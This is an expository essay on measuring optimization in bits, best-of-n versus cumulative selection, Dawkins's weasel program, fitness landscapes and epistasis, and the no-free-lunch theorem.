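John Wentworth (johnswentworth) asked whether one extra bit of observation could ever add more than one bit of optimization. According to *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, it can add arbitrarily many. In the five-digit game, a player who sees only four digits and guesses the last can remove 2.17 bits of entropy. Seeing the fifth digit raises this to 5 bits, a gain of 2.83 bits from one extra bit of information.

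Suppose a display shows 100 random binary digits, protected by a lock with 4,096 possible combinations. Only the right combination lets a person replace the digits with any string they like. Getting a particular string counts as 100 bits of optimization. Someone who guesses the combination succeeds one time in 4,096, so their expected power is about 0.02 bits. Someone who has seen all 12 bits of the combination has an expected power of 100 bits. Learning the last of those 12 bits raises the chance of success from one half to certainty, which adds 50 bits of expected power.

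This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, even though a blind guesser removes only about 0.02 bits of entropy on average and 12 bits of information let someone remove 100. *Proof Explained* emphasizes that ΔH_open is the best blind result from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. If the starting distribution had the combination fixed at 1207, a blind controller that always enters 1207 would remove all 100 bits, so ΔH_open is 100. The theorem therefore allows a reduction of up to 100 + 12 = 112 bits, and the person who knows the combination stays within that limit.

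Such a generous limit makes the theorem less useful for detecting knowledge. If we see someone change the display to the string they wanted, we can't conclude from the theorem that they knew anything about the combination. The theorem is more useful in the five-digit game, where ΔH_open is only 1 bit. A player who removes 2.17 bits must have at least 1.17 bits of information, although the player who sees four digits actually has 4 bits.

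*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* cautions that a small observation has such large effects only if the world is already set up to allow them. Somebody had to build the lock, and the essay leaves open whether anything like a lock could arise spontaneously.

### Optimization at a distance

Wentworth also argued that optimization can only weaken as its effects travel. Here, the number of bits is the relative entropy between what happens with the optimizer and what would happen under some reference behaviour.

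Setting a switch to 1 is 1 bit of optimization if the reference is a switch equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose a faulty wire connects the switch to a lamp and reverses the signal one time in ten. The lamp is then on 90% of the time, which is 0.53 bits. If a second wire with the same fault connects the lamp to a bell, the bell rings 82% of the time, which is 0.32 bits.

In general, let A be the optimizer's output and M anything further along. Let P be the distribution with the optimizer and Q the reference distribution. If the rest of the world responds to A in the same way in both cases, then

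D(P_M‖Q_M) ≤ D(P_A‖Q_A)

This is a form of the data-processing inequality. Relative entropy measures how quickly an observer gathers evidence that the switch isn't fair. Someone listening to the bell can't gather that evidence faster than someone watching the switch, because the watcher could simulate the wires and the bell.

One reader applied this to a video game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs a second, so a player can enter 36 million bits in an hour. If the reference is random key-pressing, the player can't guarantee any event whose probability under random pressing is below 2^−36,000,000. But if the reference is a player who never touches the keyboard, pressing one key counts as infinitely many bits, and the inequality sets no limit.

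Even a few bits of optimization can have enormous effects. Another reader imagined sending a server a few lines of code that start a superintelligent AI, which then transforms the world. The sender has exerted only a modest number of bits, because the chance of typing the same lines at random isn't very small. Wentworth agreed, but pointed out that the sender would need more bits to choose the AI's goal.

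The inequality needs an adjustment if the optimizer observes the world before acting. Someone who looks at a fair switch and flips it only when it is at 0 will flip it half the time. Their actions alone look like coin tosses and contain no optimization, yet the switch gains 1 bit, which comes from the mutual information between the actions and the switch's initial position. If the reference is random action, the optimization at any distance is at most the bits in the output plus the bits of mutual information. For the locked display, the chosen string contributes 100 bits and the observed combination 12, so the limit is again 112.

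## Why does cumulative selection succeed where blind sampling fails?

Blind sampling takes about 2^k trials on average to find a k-bit result, so each extra bit doubles the average number of trials. A search that stops after 2^k trials still has about a 37% chance of finding nothing. At a billion trials a second, a 60-bit result takes about 37 years on average and a 100-bit result about 40 trillion years. Faster equipment hardly helps, because a machine a thousand times as fast can find results with only about ten more bits in the same time.

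### The best of n draws

Best-of-n selection draws n independent candidates and keeps the best one. To work out how good the winner will be, we can describe each candidate by u, the fraction of the baseline that is at least as good. Assuming for now that no two candidates tie, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because one candidate in a hundred is in the top 1%, one in two is in the top half, and so on. The candidate's optimization power is −log₂ u, which exceeds k bits with probability 2^−k, so each additional bit halves the probability.

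The lifetimes of lamps that fail at random but never wear out follow the same pattern, which mathematicians call the exponential distribution. *Probable Approximate Coordination* (2023) includes a short proof of how long the last of n such lamps survives. Suppose one lamp lasts 1/ln 2, or 1.44, years on average, just as one blind draw averages 1.44 bits. With n lamps burning, the first failure comes after 1.44/n years on average. The other n − 1 lamps are as good as new, so the next failure takes another 1.44/(n − 1) years, and the last lamp takes a full 1.44 years after the one before it. Adding up these waits gives the average lifetime of the last lamp, and likewise the expected optimization power of the best of n draws:

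E(OP) = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / ln 2 = H_n / ln 2

The sum H_n is called the nth harmonic number. For large n the formula comes to about log₂ n + 0.83 bits.

Relative entropy needs a different calculation. The probability that all n draws are worse than a given u is (1 − u)^n, so the winner has a probability density of n(1 − u)^(n−1) at u, while a single draw has a density of 1 everywhere. The relative entropy is the average of log₂ of this ratio over the winners. Since ln(1 − u) averages −1/n for winners, that is

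D = log₂ n − ((n − 1)/n) log₂ e

| Number of draws | Expected optimization power (bits) | Relative entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 8.5 |
| 1 million | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| 10 billion | 34.1 | 31.8 |

Part of the gap between the columns exists before any selection. One blind draw averages 1.44 bits of optimization power, but its relative entropy is zero because its distribution is the baseline.

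The rest of the gap arises because best-of-n selection has no sharp cut-off. A filter that passes only the top thousandth of candidates has a relative entropy of 9.97 bits, since, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains, a filter's relative entropy is minus the logarithm of the fraction that passes. The candidates that pass average 11.41 bits of optimization power, 1.44 bits more than the filter's relative entropy. The best of 1,000 draws misses the top thousandth 37% of the time, which lowers its relative entropy by 1.44 bits compared with the filter, but its expected optimization power by only 0.61 bits.

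Ties lower both figures. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that the formula for D, which many earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Their example is a fair coin for which heads is better. The best of 1,000 tosses is almost certainly heads, so the relative entropy is 1 bit, but the formula gives 8.5. The formula is accurate when the same candidate is unlikely to come up twice among the n draws. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same limit from exponential variables and shows that it is exact if the scores vary continuously and no two candidates have the same score.

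Either way, each extra draw soon adds very little. The best of nine draws already beats a fresh draw nine times in ten, and going from a thousand draws to a million adds only 10 bits. OpenAI calculates that reaching a relative entropy of 10 nats (the natural-logarithm equivalent of 14.4 bits) would take about 60,000 draws. This is one reason developers of language models don't rely on best-of-n sampling alone.

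### A ceiling on filtering

Hiring is often a form of best-of-n selection. In *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, Wentworth considers someone who needs collaborators for a very hard project, such as genetically engineering a mythical manticore. Each extra bit of requirements doubles the number of people to test. With about 10 billion people in the world, even an employer who tests everybody can select for only roughly 34 bits.

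Strict requirements use up those bits quickly. Wentworth gives the example of requiring a one-in-a-million expert in developmental biology, which takes 20 bits. If skills were independent, about 10,000 people would qualify. Also requiring writing skill in the top 1 in 32 would leave about 300, and adding mathematics at the same level would leave nine. One more requirement of that kind would probably leave nobody. Real skills are correlated, which helps the employer, but Wentworth argues that the correlations are too weak to stop the number of candidates from falling exponentially.

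Training doesn't have this limit, because the time to teach two unrelated skills is the sum of the times for each. Suppose a job needs five independent skills, each at a level that 1 person in 32 reaches. An employer who only filters has to test about 34 million people. If four of the skills can be taught, the employer can test 32 people for the fifth and train the one who passes.

The argument depends on the training working, and Wentworth admits that most institutions don't know how to train people well. His explanation is that a training programme needs a test to show whether it works, and anyone with such a test can use it to select people instead, which is cheaper when the job requires only a few bits. A later reviewer of the essay thought that training programmes for researchers had also mostly worked by selection, and suggested selecting for whatever is hardest to teach and training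 the rest.

The same limit applies to designs. An engineer who generates a million random designs and keeps the best gets about 21 bits of optimization. To get further without generating far more designs, the engineer has to modify the best one instead of discarding it and generating new ones at random.

### The weasel program

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Dawkins used a computer program to show how much difference cumulative selection makes. The target was a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^28, or about 1.2 × 10^40, possible strings of that length, so typing the line at random is a 133-bit result. Dawkins estimated that his computer would need about 10^30 years to find it by blind sampling.

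The simplest form of cumulative selection to analyse is a guessing game. A player guesses all 28 characters at random, learns which ones are right, keeps those, and guesses the others again. A given character is still wrong after r rounds with probability (26/27)^r, so the probability that the whole line is right by then is

(1 − (26/27)^r)^28

The lamp calculation also gives the average number of rounds. Each character behaves like a lamp with an average lifetime of 1/ln(27/26) = 26.5 rounds, where becoming correct corresponds to failing, and the game ends when the last of the 28 characters is correct. The 28th harmonic number is 3.927, and 3.927 × 26.5 is about 104. Rounding waiting times up to whole rounds adds about half a round, so the average is about 105 rounds.

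Dawkins's own program copied a parent string many times, with a small chance of error at each position, and chose the copy that most resembled the target as the next parent. It didn't lock correct letters in place. Dawkins reported three runs, which took 43, 64 and 41 generations, but didn't give the number of copies or the error rate.

In the version of the weasel program that Wesley Elsberry wrote for *The “Weasel” Saga*, each generation has 250 copies, and each position in a copy has a 1 in 27 chance of being replaced by a random character. The run Elsberry prints began with no letters correct and reached the target in 41 generations, or 10,250 strings. The best of 10,250 random strings would typically have six or seven letters right.

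Most errors in copying do harm. If C letters are already right and the error rate is μ, Elsberry's formula for the average change in the number of correct letters from parent to copy simplifies to

μ(28/27 − C)

Once a parent has at least two letters right, its copies have fewer correct letters than it does, on average. With 20 right and an error rate of 1 in 27 per letter, the average copy has 0.7 fewer correct letters than its parent.

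The program still makes progress because it keeps only the best copy from each generation. At this error rate, about 36% of copies have no changes, so about 90 of the 250 copies in each generation are identical to the parent. The best copy is therefore almost never worse than the parent, and occasionally it is better. This preserves progress as locking would, without any rule that protects correct letters.

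Progress slows near the end because few copies correct one of the remaining errors without introducing a new one. Elsberry's run reached ten correct letters in ten generations, but the last four letters took 16. Correcting the last wrong letter takes about eight generations on average.

Cumulative selection depends heavily on the error rate. If the rate is zero, every copy is identical and nothing improves. If every position is redrawn each time, the copies inherit nothing and the program becomes a blind sampler. *Dawkins Weasel* (Crouse, 2018) is a classroom model that lets students test this by changing the number of offspring and the error rate, or by turning selection off.

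### Costs that add and costs that multiply

Getting one character right takes 27 random guesses on average. A blind sampler has to get all 28 right in the same attempt, so these costs multiply:

27 × 27 × … × 27 = 27^28 ≈ 1.2 × 10^40 strings

In the guessing game, a character that is right stays right while the player works on the others. The costs then add:

27 + 27 + … + 27 = 28 × 27 = 756 guesses of single characters

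The game finishes in 105 rounds instead of 756 because the player guesses again at every wrong character in each round. Because inheritance preserves each gain, the numbers of trials needed for separate gains add instead of multiplying.

Cumulative selection needs both copying and a score that rewards partial gains. Without both, the trials needed for each gain multiply instead of adding. Suppose we kept the copying in the weasel program but replaced its score with a pass or fail. Every string except the complete line would fail equally, so the choice of parent would be arbitrary and the program would try something like 10^40 strings before finding the line. Keeping the score but removing the copying gives best-of-n selection, which gets no further than six or seven correct letters.

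In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) uses a safe to illustrate the value of partial credit. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so the correct combination is one of 100^10, a 66-bit result however the thief finds it. A thief who tries combinations blindly will need about 5 × 10^19 attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in all.

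Dawkins used clouds to explain what cumulative selection requires. In a passage quoted in *Weasels, clouds and biomorphs, part II* (2009), he points out that clouds sometimes break up into "daughter" clouds. For selection to accumulate, a daughter cloud would have to resemble its parent more than it resembles other clouds, and a cloud's chances of lasting and producing copies would have to depend on its shape. Neither is true, so a cloud that looks like a weasel does so by chance, and later clouds cannot build on the resemblance.

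### Replacing 20,000 genes

The mathematician Herbert Wilf and the biologist Warren Ewens applied the guessing game to genomes in *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010) to answer the claim that evolution by mutation would take an impossibly long time. The claim assumes that L genes all need to be replaced by better versions. If a fraction 1/K of the possible versions of each gene are better than the present one, the probability of improving all L genes in a single round of trials is 1/K^L, so the change would take about K^L rounds.

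Wilf and Ewens reply that this calculation throws away every success. When a better gene for the eye has spread through a population, the population doesn't lose it while a better gene for the liver is spreading. If successes are kept, the number of rounds is approximately

(ln L + 0.577) / ln(K/(K − 1)) + 1/2

This repeats the calculation for the 28 letters, using ln L + 0.577 to approximate the harmonic number. The result grows roughly as K ln L.

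They chose L = 20,000, the approximate number of human genes. To estimate K, they assumed a million births a year and about five new mutations per birth in genes or the regions that regulate them, or about 250 per gene per year. They then guessed that one mutation in 10,000 is favourable. Each gene therefore gets a favourable mutation about once in 40 years, so K = 40 and one round stands for one year.

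With these values, the formula gives about 414 rounds if successes are kept, compared with 40^20,000, or about 10^32,041, if they are lost. (The paper gives 390 rounds because its example omits the formula's smaller terms, and 10^34,040 because of an arithmetic error.) Doubling the number of genes would add only 27 rounds if successes are kept, but would square the number of rounds if they are lost.

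The 414 rounds can't be a forecast. Taken literally, they would mean that a human population could replace every one of its genes in about four centuries, but a favourable mutation needs many generations just to spread. The model treats a mutation as established as soon as it appears. Wilf and Ewens themselves say this needs correcting, because many favourable mutations disappear by chance before they spread. The model also assumes that each gene can improve independently and that a better version is always one mutation away.

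The paper refutes the argument it was written to answer, because that argument depended entirely on multiplying the probabilities. The paper doesn't establish how long evolution takes. Anyone who still argues that evolution had too little time would have to show that the gains can't accumulate separately, or that they spread too slowly.

### Two watchmakers

Partial gains can survive without copying if the parts hold together by themselves. Simon illustrates this with two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers often telephone, and a watchmaker who answers has to put down his work. When Tempus does this, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is assembling.

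Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus needs to make 1,000 additions in a row without an interruption, and the probability of that is 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 units for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but each unit takes only ten additions, so the probability of finishing it without an interruption is 0.99^10, or about 90%.

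Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. The true ratio under these assumptions is nearer 2,000. If p is the chance of an interruption, completing s additions in a row takes on average

((1 − p)^−s − 1) / p

attempted additions. For Tempus, s is 1,000 and the answer is about 2.3 million. For Hora, s is 10 and the answer is 10.6 per unit, or about 1,170 for all 111 units. Simon's shortcut charges Hora for only five parts per attempt, although most of his attempts run to all ten.

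Hora's advantage depends on how often the telephone rings. With a 0.1% chance of an interruption at each addition, Tempus needs about 1,720 additions and Hora about 1,120, so Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long. With no interruptions, Tempus would be slightly faster, because he doesn't assemble intermediate units.

Simon concludes that the time needed to evolve a complex form depends critically on the number and distribution of stable intermediate forms. He suggests this is why so many complex things consist of parts within parts, as bodies consist of organs, organs of tissues, and tissues of cells. Other arrangements may be possible but would take too long to arise.

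Simon had in mind a 1955 calculation by Homer Jacobson, who estimated the time needed for evolution from the improbability of the final state, without allowing for stable intermediates. Jacobson's estimates were so long that evolution seemed unlikely. Simon used the same approach but included the intermediates, and his estimates were far shorter.

Simon warns against taking the numbers seriously. The watchmakers always pick up the right part next, so blind assembly by Tempus's method would be much harder in nature than the parable suggests. The clicking safe may instead overstate the difficulty of blind search, since it treats every combination as equally likely at the start. Simon doesn't decide which is the better model of evolution. Neither model shows whether stable intermediates exist for a particular eye or enzyme, which biologists have to find out case by case.

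### The objection that the target is fixed

The weasel program compares every string with a phrase that Dawkins chose in advance. Werner Gitt and Carl Wieland objected in a creationist magazine in 1998 that this brings in the intelligence that natural selection is supposed to do without. TalkOrigins Archive's *Claim CF011.1* (2003) replies that Dawkins presented the program as a demonstration of selection, not as a simulation of evolution.

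Dawkins had raised the problem himself. *The Blind Watchmaker* calls the program "misleading in important ways", above all because evolution has no distant goal. A real organism has to survive and reproduce as it is, and it gains nothing from resembling some future descendant.

The objection is right that all 133 bits needed to specify the phrase were in the computer before the first generation. A program that just printed the phrase would have been much faster. The weasel program therefore isn't evidence that selection creates information that didn't already exist.

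But this doesn't affect Dawkins's comparison. The blind sampler checks its strings against the same phrase, so it has the same advantage, yet it still needs 10^40 strings. The weasel program differs only in giving credit for partial matches and letting later strings inherit them.

The argument also works without a fixed target. In Wilf and Ewens's estimate of K, any version of a gene that beats the present one counts as a success, so nobody has to specify the final genome. In *Climbing Mount Improbable*, Dawkins describes other people's programs for evolving spiders' webs, which score each web by how many flies it catches and contain no description of a finished web.

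More importantly, the weasel program omits the possibility that intermediate steps bring no benefit. Every correct letter raises the score by the same amount whatever the other letters are, so some single change always improves an unfinished string. The program ranks METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEM just below the finished line, though it would be useless as a password. Whether half an eye or half an enzyme is worth having depends on the fitness landscape. On a rugged landscape, where epistasis is strong, a search that keeps only improvements can get stuck, as in Peck and Waxman's example.

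### Biomorphs

Dawkins's second program in the same book has no target. It draws branching figures called biomorphs, whose shapes depend on nine numbers that serve as genes. The program displays offspring that each differ slightly from their parent, and the user picks one to breed from. According to a review in the London Review of Books, simple ancestors quickly gave rise to lifelike figures with names such as "scorpion", "tree frog" and "fox". The reviewer adds that the nine genes define a nine-dimensional space in which neighbours are one mutation apart, so a breeder can get from any biomorph to any other through a series of single mutations.

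The user can breed towards something without knowing in advance what it will look like. Dawkins acknowledged that this is still artificial selection, because a person chooses by eye which figures reproduce. In nature, the effects of genes on the body determine which genes survive.

Biomorphs also show that selection can act only on the variants that mutation produces. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, found that random mutation produces some biomorph shapes many orders of magnitude more often than others, with a strong bias toward simple ones. In their simulations of evolving populations, a moderately fit shape that arose often could prevail over a fitter shape that rarely arose. In the guessing game, every correct letter is equally easy to find. If one gain turns up once in 27 trials and another once in a billion,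 the expected numbers of trials still add, but the rare gain accounts for nearly all of the total.

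## When does step-by-step selection work, and when does it get stuck?

Cumulative selection needs offspring that resemble their parents, a score that rewards partial gains, and better results within reach of good ones. The weasel program met the third condition because some single change always improved an unfinished line. For a real gene or organism, whether that condition holds depends on the fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every point in the search space and specifies which points are one step apart.

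The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the idea of a fitness landscape in 1932. For genomes, one step usually means one mutation. A peak is a genome that no single mutation can improve, and a valley is a stretch of less fit genomes between peaks. Wright thought selection would easily carry a species to the nearest peak, but he found it hard to explain how the species could then reach a higher peak across a valley.

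A genome of 5 million sites has 15 million neighbours, and it is on a peak only if none of them is fitter. The image of hills is misleading in this respect, because a hiker can choose only among the points of the compass.

### How interactions between sites create peaks

In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) simplifies by giving each site only two versions, such as a and A. Suppose AB is fitter than ab. Without epistasis, changing a to A adds the same amount of fitness whether the other site has b or B. In magnitude epistasis, the change always helps, but the amount depends on the other site. In sign epistasis, the change helps with one version of the other site and harms with the other. In reciprocal sign epistasis, the same is also true of changing b to B, so Ab and aB are both less fit than ab, and a valley lies between ab and AB.

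A landscape without sign epistasis has a single peak, and a population whose genomes have n sites reaches it in at most n improvements because no site has to change twice. A second peak requires reciprocal sign epistasis, but that doesn't guarantee one, because changing a third site may open an uphill path around the fitness valley.

Suppose abc has a fitness of 1.0, Abc and aBc have 0.9, and ABc has 1.4. A population at abc can't reach ABc through Abc or aBc without losing fitness. But if abC has 1.1, AbC has 1.2 and ABC has 1.3, the population can gain C, then A, then B, and then lose C, with fitness rising at every step.

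### The two extremes of the NK model

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed the NK model in the late 1980s to study landscapes with different amounts of epistasis. A genome in the model has N sites, and each site's contribution to fitness depends on its own letter and the letters at K other sites. The modeller usually draws these contributions at random. If K is zero, there is no epistasis. If K is N − 1, every site affects every other, so changing one letter gives every site a new contribution.

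In Peck and Waxman's example, a population without epistasis reaches the best possible genome. With maximal epistasis, a population whose genome has L sites stops improving after about ln(3L − 1) improvements, or about 17 for 5 million sites.

Let u be the fraction of all genomes that are fitter than the present one. With maximal epistasis, the next improvement is equally likely to land on any of those fitter genomes, so it multiplies u by a random number between 0 and 1. This lowers the natural logarithm of u by 1 on average. The population is likely to stop once u falls to about 1 in 15 million, because it then probably has no fitter neighbour. Getting there takes about ln(15 million), or 16.5, improvements.

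Those improvements are worth 1.44 bits each on average, or about 24 bits in all, and the population has to test something like 15 million mutants to find them and reach a point where no others remain. The best of 15 million blind draws would be worth about 25 bits, so cumulative selection does no better than best-of-n selection here. Inheritance doesn't help on this landscape because the mutants of a fit parent are no better than random genomes.

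### Where measured landscapes lie

For decades, biologists could measure only tiny landscapes. In a survey that Kaznatcheev cites, half of the twelve studies covered four or five sites. One bacterial example had a single peak and no sign epistasis, while an enzyme from the malaria parasite had two peaks.

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues reported a much larger landscape. They edited nine DNA letters in the gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks, and measured how well *E. coli* bacteria grew with the drug present. They measured nearly all of the 262,144 sequences that nine letters allow.

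Papkou and colleagues found 514 peaks, where a landscape without epistasis would have one. If fitness were random, each sequence would have a one in 28 chance of being fitter than all 27 of its neighbours, so the roughly 135,000 sequences among which the 514 peaks lie would alone include about 4,800 peaks. This landscape is therefore rugged, but far less rugged than a random one.

Many uphill paths also lead to the landscape's highest peaks. According to Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to ‘Peak’ Fitness* (2023), many sequences lie on the slopes of those peaks, and the ecologist James O'Dwyer noted that this wasn't guaranteed.

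Results are similar for stretches of DNA that bind regulatory proteins. In *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor*, the shortest uphill path from a sequence to a high peak averages 7.5 mutations, although the two differ at only 5.4 positions on average, so populations can reach high peaks but have to take detours. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* finds that peaks are about as far apart as randomly chosen sequences. Scattered peaks may be easier to reach from many different starting points than peaks clustered together.

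Step-by-step selection can be harder with RNA. Kun and Szathmáry (2015), in *Fitness Landscapes of Functional RNAs*, describe an experiment that tested nearly all 280 trillion RNAs of 24 letters for binding to GTP. The sequences that bound GTP cluster around several fitness peaks with no sequence or shape in common, so knowing one peak gives little help in finding another.

Each of these experiments measured one function of a small piece of sequence in one environment, so none of them shows that a whole genome is easy to improve.

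### When finding a target takes too long

A population can also fail because the landscape is flat. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) asked how the time to discover a new function grows with sequence length L. They distinguish polynomial time, which grows like L² or L³, from exponential time, which multiplies by a fixed factor with each added letter and soon becomes far too long.

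In the basic model, every sequence close enough to a target performs the function, and all others are equally unfit. The population therefore drifts until it happens upon a working sequence. How long this takes depends on whether the function tolerates errors at more or less than three-quarters of the sites. A random sequence is wrong at about three-quarters of its sites, so drift carries a population towards that distance from the target and away from anything closer. If working sequences must be closer, finding one takes exponential time, even for a population that starts only a few steps away.

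If a function needs 1,000 letters but tolerates errors in half of them, only about one random sequence in 10^64 qualifies. Searching with more populations in parallel doesn't solve the problem, and recombination shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence length.

Chatterjee and colleagues propose that evolution escapes through "regeneration", a process that keeps producing fresh starting sequences a few mutations from the target. Gene duplication could do this, since it supplies spare copies of a gene that already does something similar. Suppose a copy of 1,000 letters needs three particular changes. It has 3,000 possible single mutations, of which three are useful at first, then two, then one. The chance that its first three mutations are the right ones is 6 in 3,000³, or one in 4.5 billion. Most copies drift away from the target, but billions of fresh copies would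 give a good chance of success without selection. Doubling the length of the gene would make the search take only eight times as long.

In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), the biologist Claus Wilke calls this close to a tautology. Wilke argues that Chatterjee et al.'s paper first assumes a landscape where evolution can't succeed, then one where it can. Wilke adds that mathematical models can give almost any search time, so only data can show which landscapes occur. Wilke's evidence includes an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

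Wilke is right that the theorems don't describe any known gene. But they do show something that isn't obvious, which is that a population on a flat fitness landscape needs to start close to the target repeatedly, not just once.

### Landscapes where even a nearby peak is out of reach

In *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019), Kaznatcheev argued that a population can fail to reach even the nearest peak, which Wright had assumed it would reach. On "hard" landscapes, an uphill path always exists, but following it takes far too long.

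One of Kaznatcheev's examples has six sites with two versions each, and a single fitness peak two mutations from the starting point. A population that always adopts the fittest available mutant takes 14 steps to reach it. Each extra pair of sites roughly doubles the number of steps. With 120 sites, the population needs about 2.3 × 10^18 steps, or 73 billion years at one step per second.

Choosing mutations more cleverly would rescue that population, but not every population. Kaznatcheev showed in 2013 that some NK landscapes with K as low as 2 have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. If a standard conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient process, even one that crosses valleys, can always find a peak on such landscapes.

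In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) join groups of eight sites into a chain in which each group interacts only with the groups next to it. Even with such simple interactions, every uphill path from one starting point is exponentially long. An algorithm that isn't confined to single uphill steps could solve the same problem efficiently. If the interactions are instead between pairs of sites and form a tree, with no loops, a population with n sites makes at most n(n + 1)/2 improvements, or 5,050 for 100 sites.

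These are worst cases, and nobody knows how common hard landscapes are in nature. A population on a hard landscape can keep improving almost indefinitely, so it isn't stuck in Wright's sense. Kaznatcheev offers this as an explanation for why some laboratory populations of bacteria never seem to stop adapting.

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant treats an organism as a rule that maps conditions to responses, and its fitness as how often it gives the ideal response. He calls a class of ideal rules evolvable if mutation and selection can get close to any rule in the class within a polynomial number of generations, using a population of polynomial size. Kaznatcheev explains that evolution in this theory is a restricted form of machine learning, because it uses only overall performance and no information about which individual responses were right.

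Some simple rules are not evolvable. Suppose the ideal response is "yes" whenever an odd number of certain switches are on, and the organism has to discover which switches count. If it has all but one of them right, it agrees with the ideal in exactly half of all conditions, the same as if it had them all wrong. Selection therefore can't favor a partly correct set of switches over a completely wrong one.

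### Ways past a valley

A population can sometimes drift through a neutral network, which is a set of equally fit genomes linked by single mutations. Its fitness stays the same, but new genomes come within one mutation's reach, and one of these may be fitter. RNA has large neutral networks because many sequences fold into the same shape. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* simulated evolution on 200 random landscapes for each of ten sets of pairing rules. Under the natural rules, more than 80% of populations reached the highest fitness on average.

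Drift can also carry a population downhill if the valley is shallow and the population is small. In a standard model of drift, a mutation that lowers fitness by 1% takes over a population of 100 about once in 170 attempts, compared with once in 100 for a neutral mutation. In a population of 10,000, its chance is about 2 in 10^46. In a large population, however, a few carriers of the harmful mutation may acquire a second, beneficial one before selection removes them, so the population can cross the valley without the harmful mutation first taking over.

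Recombination can make longer jumps than single mutations. Computer scientists study this with "Royal Road" functions, in which fitness rises only when a whole block of letters is right. But recombination can break up a completed block. In *Heuristic algorithms in evolutionary computation and modular organization of biological macromolecules*, Spirov and Myasnikova (2022) therefore recommend methods that protect completed blocks. They expect these methods to speed up the laboratory evolution of molecules made of several working parts.

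Finally, the landscape can change. Some versions of the enzyme are valuable in the presence of trimethoprim but would bring little benefit without it, so a peak in one environment may be a slope in another. A part can also spread because it is good at one function, even if it is useless at first for the function it eventually takes on. *The Cosmic Zoo* cites the biologist François Jacob's description of evolution as a tinkerer that adapts existing structures to new uses.

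### Irreducible complexity

The biochemist Michael Behe argued in *Darwin's Black Box* (1996) that some biological systems lie beyond valleys that evolution couldn't plausibly cross. Behe calls a system irreducibly complex if it consists of several well-matched parts and stops working when any one of them is missing. A mousetrap without its spring, for example, catches no mice. Behe's examples from biology include blood clotting and the bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail that some bacteria use to swim. If a system with one part missing does nothing, selection doesn't favor keeping it while the last part evolves.

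Biologists reply that removing a part from the finished system doesn't reproduce an earlier stage of its history. In the three-site example above, ABc is irreducibly complex by Behe's test, because losing either A or B leaves the organism worse off than if it had neither. Yet a population can reach ABc by improvements alone if it gains C along the way and later loses it, leaving no trace of C in the finished system.

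Parts can also become essential after they arrive, as the geneticist Hermann Muller described in 1918. Suppose one protein does a job alone. A second protein then spreads because it helps the first. The first protein can now change in ways that work better with the helper but fail without it. Each change is an improvement, but by the end neither protein works alone.

The flagellum illustrates the third reply, a change of function. Part of it closely resembles a needle that some bacteria use to inject proteins into other cells. The needle is probably a descendant of the flagellum, not its ancestor, but it shows that some of the flagellum's parts can be useful without the rest.

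Behe had conceded that nobody can rule out indirect routes, but he thought they become less likely as the number of parts grows. This doesn't follow from the definition of irreducible complexity, so someone would have to estimate how many routes exist and how likely each is. The replies refute the argument that such systems can't evolve step by step, but they don't show how any particular system evolved.

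### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready's theorem puts a limit on every search method at once. Suppose a search examines m different points, never the same one twice, and writes down their scores in order as a list d. Both the search space and the set of possible scores are finite. For any two searches a and b and any list d,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b), summed over every possible landscape f

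So if all landscapes are equally likely, every search has the same chance of producing any given list of scores. Therefore, no search beats blind sampling without repeats, and moving towards higher scores works no better than moving towards lower ones.

Three points, A, B and C, are enough to show why. Each scores 0 or 1, which gives eight landscapes. One search always checks A and then B. A second checks B first, then A if B scored 1 or C if B scored 0. The table lists the scores each search finds.

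| Scores at A, B, C | A, then B | B, then A or C |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Across the eight landscapes, each search gets every possible pair of scores exactly twice, so each finds a 1 in six of them. The second search uses B's score to choose its next point, but this doesn't help, because that point is equally likely to score 0 or 1 whatever B scored.

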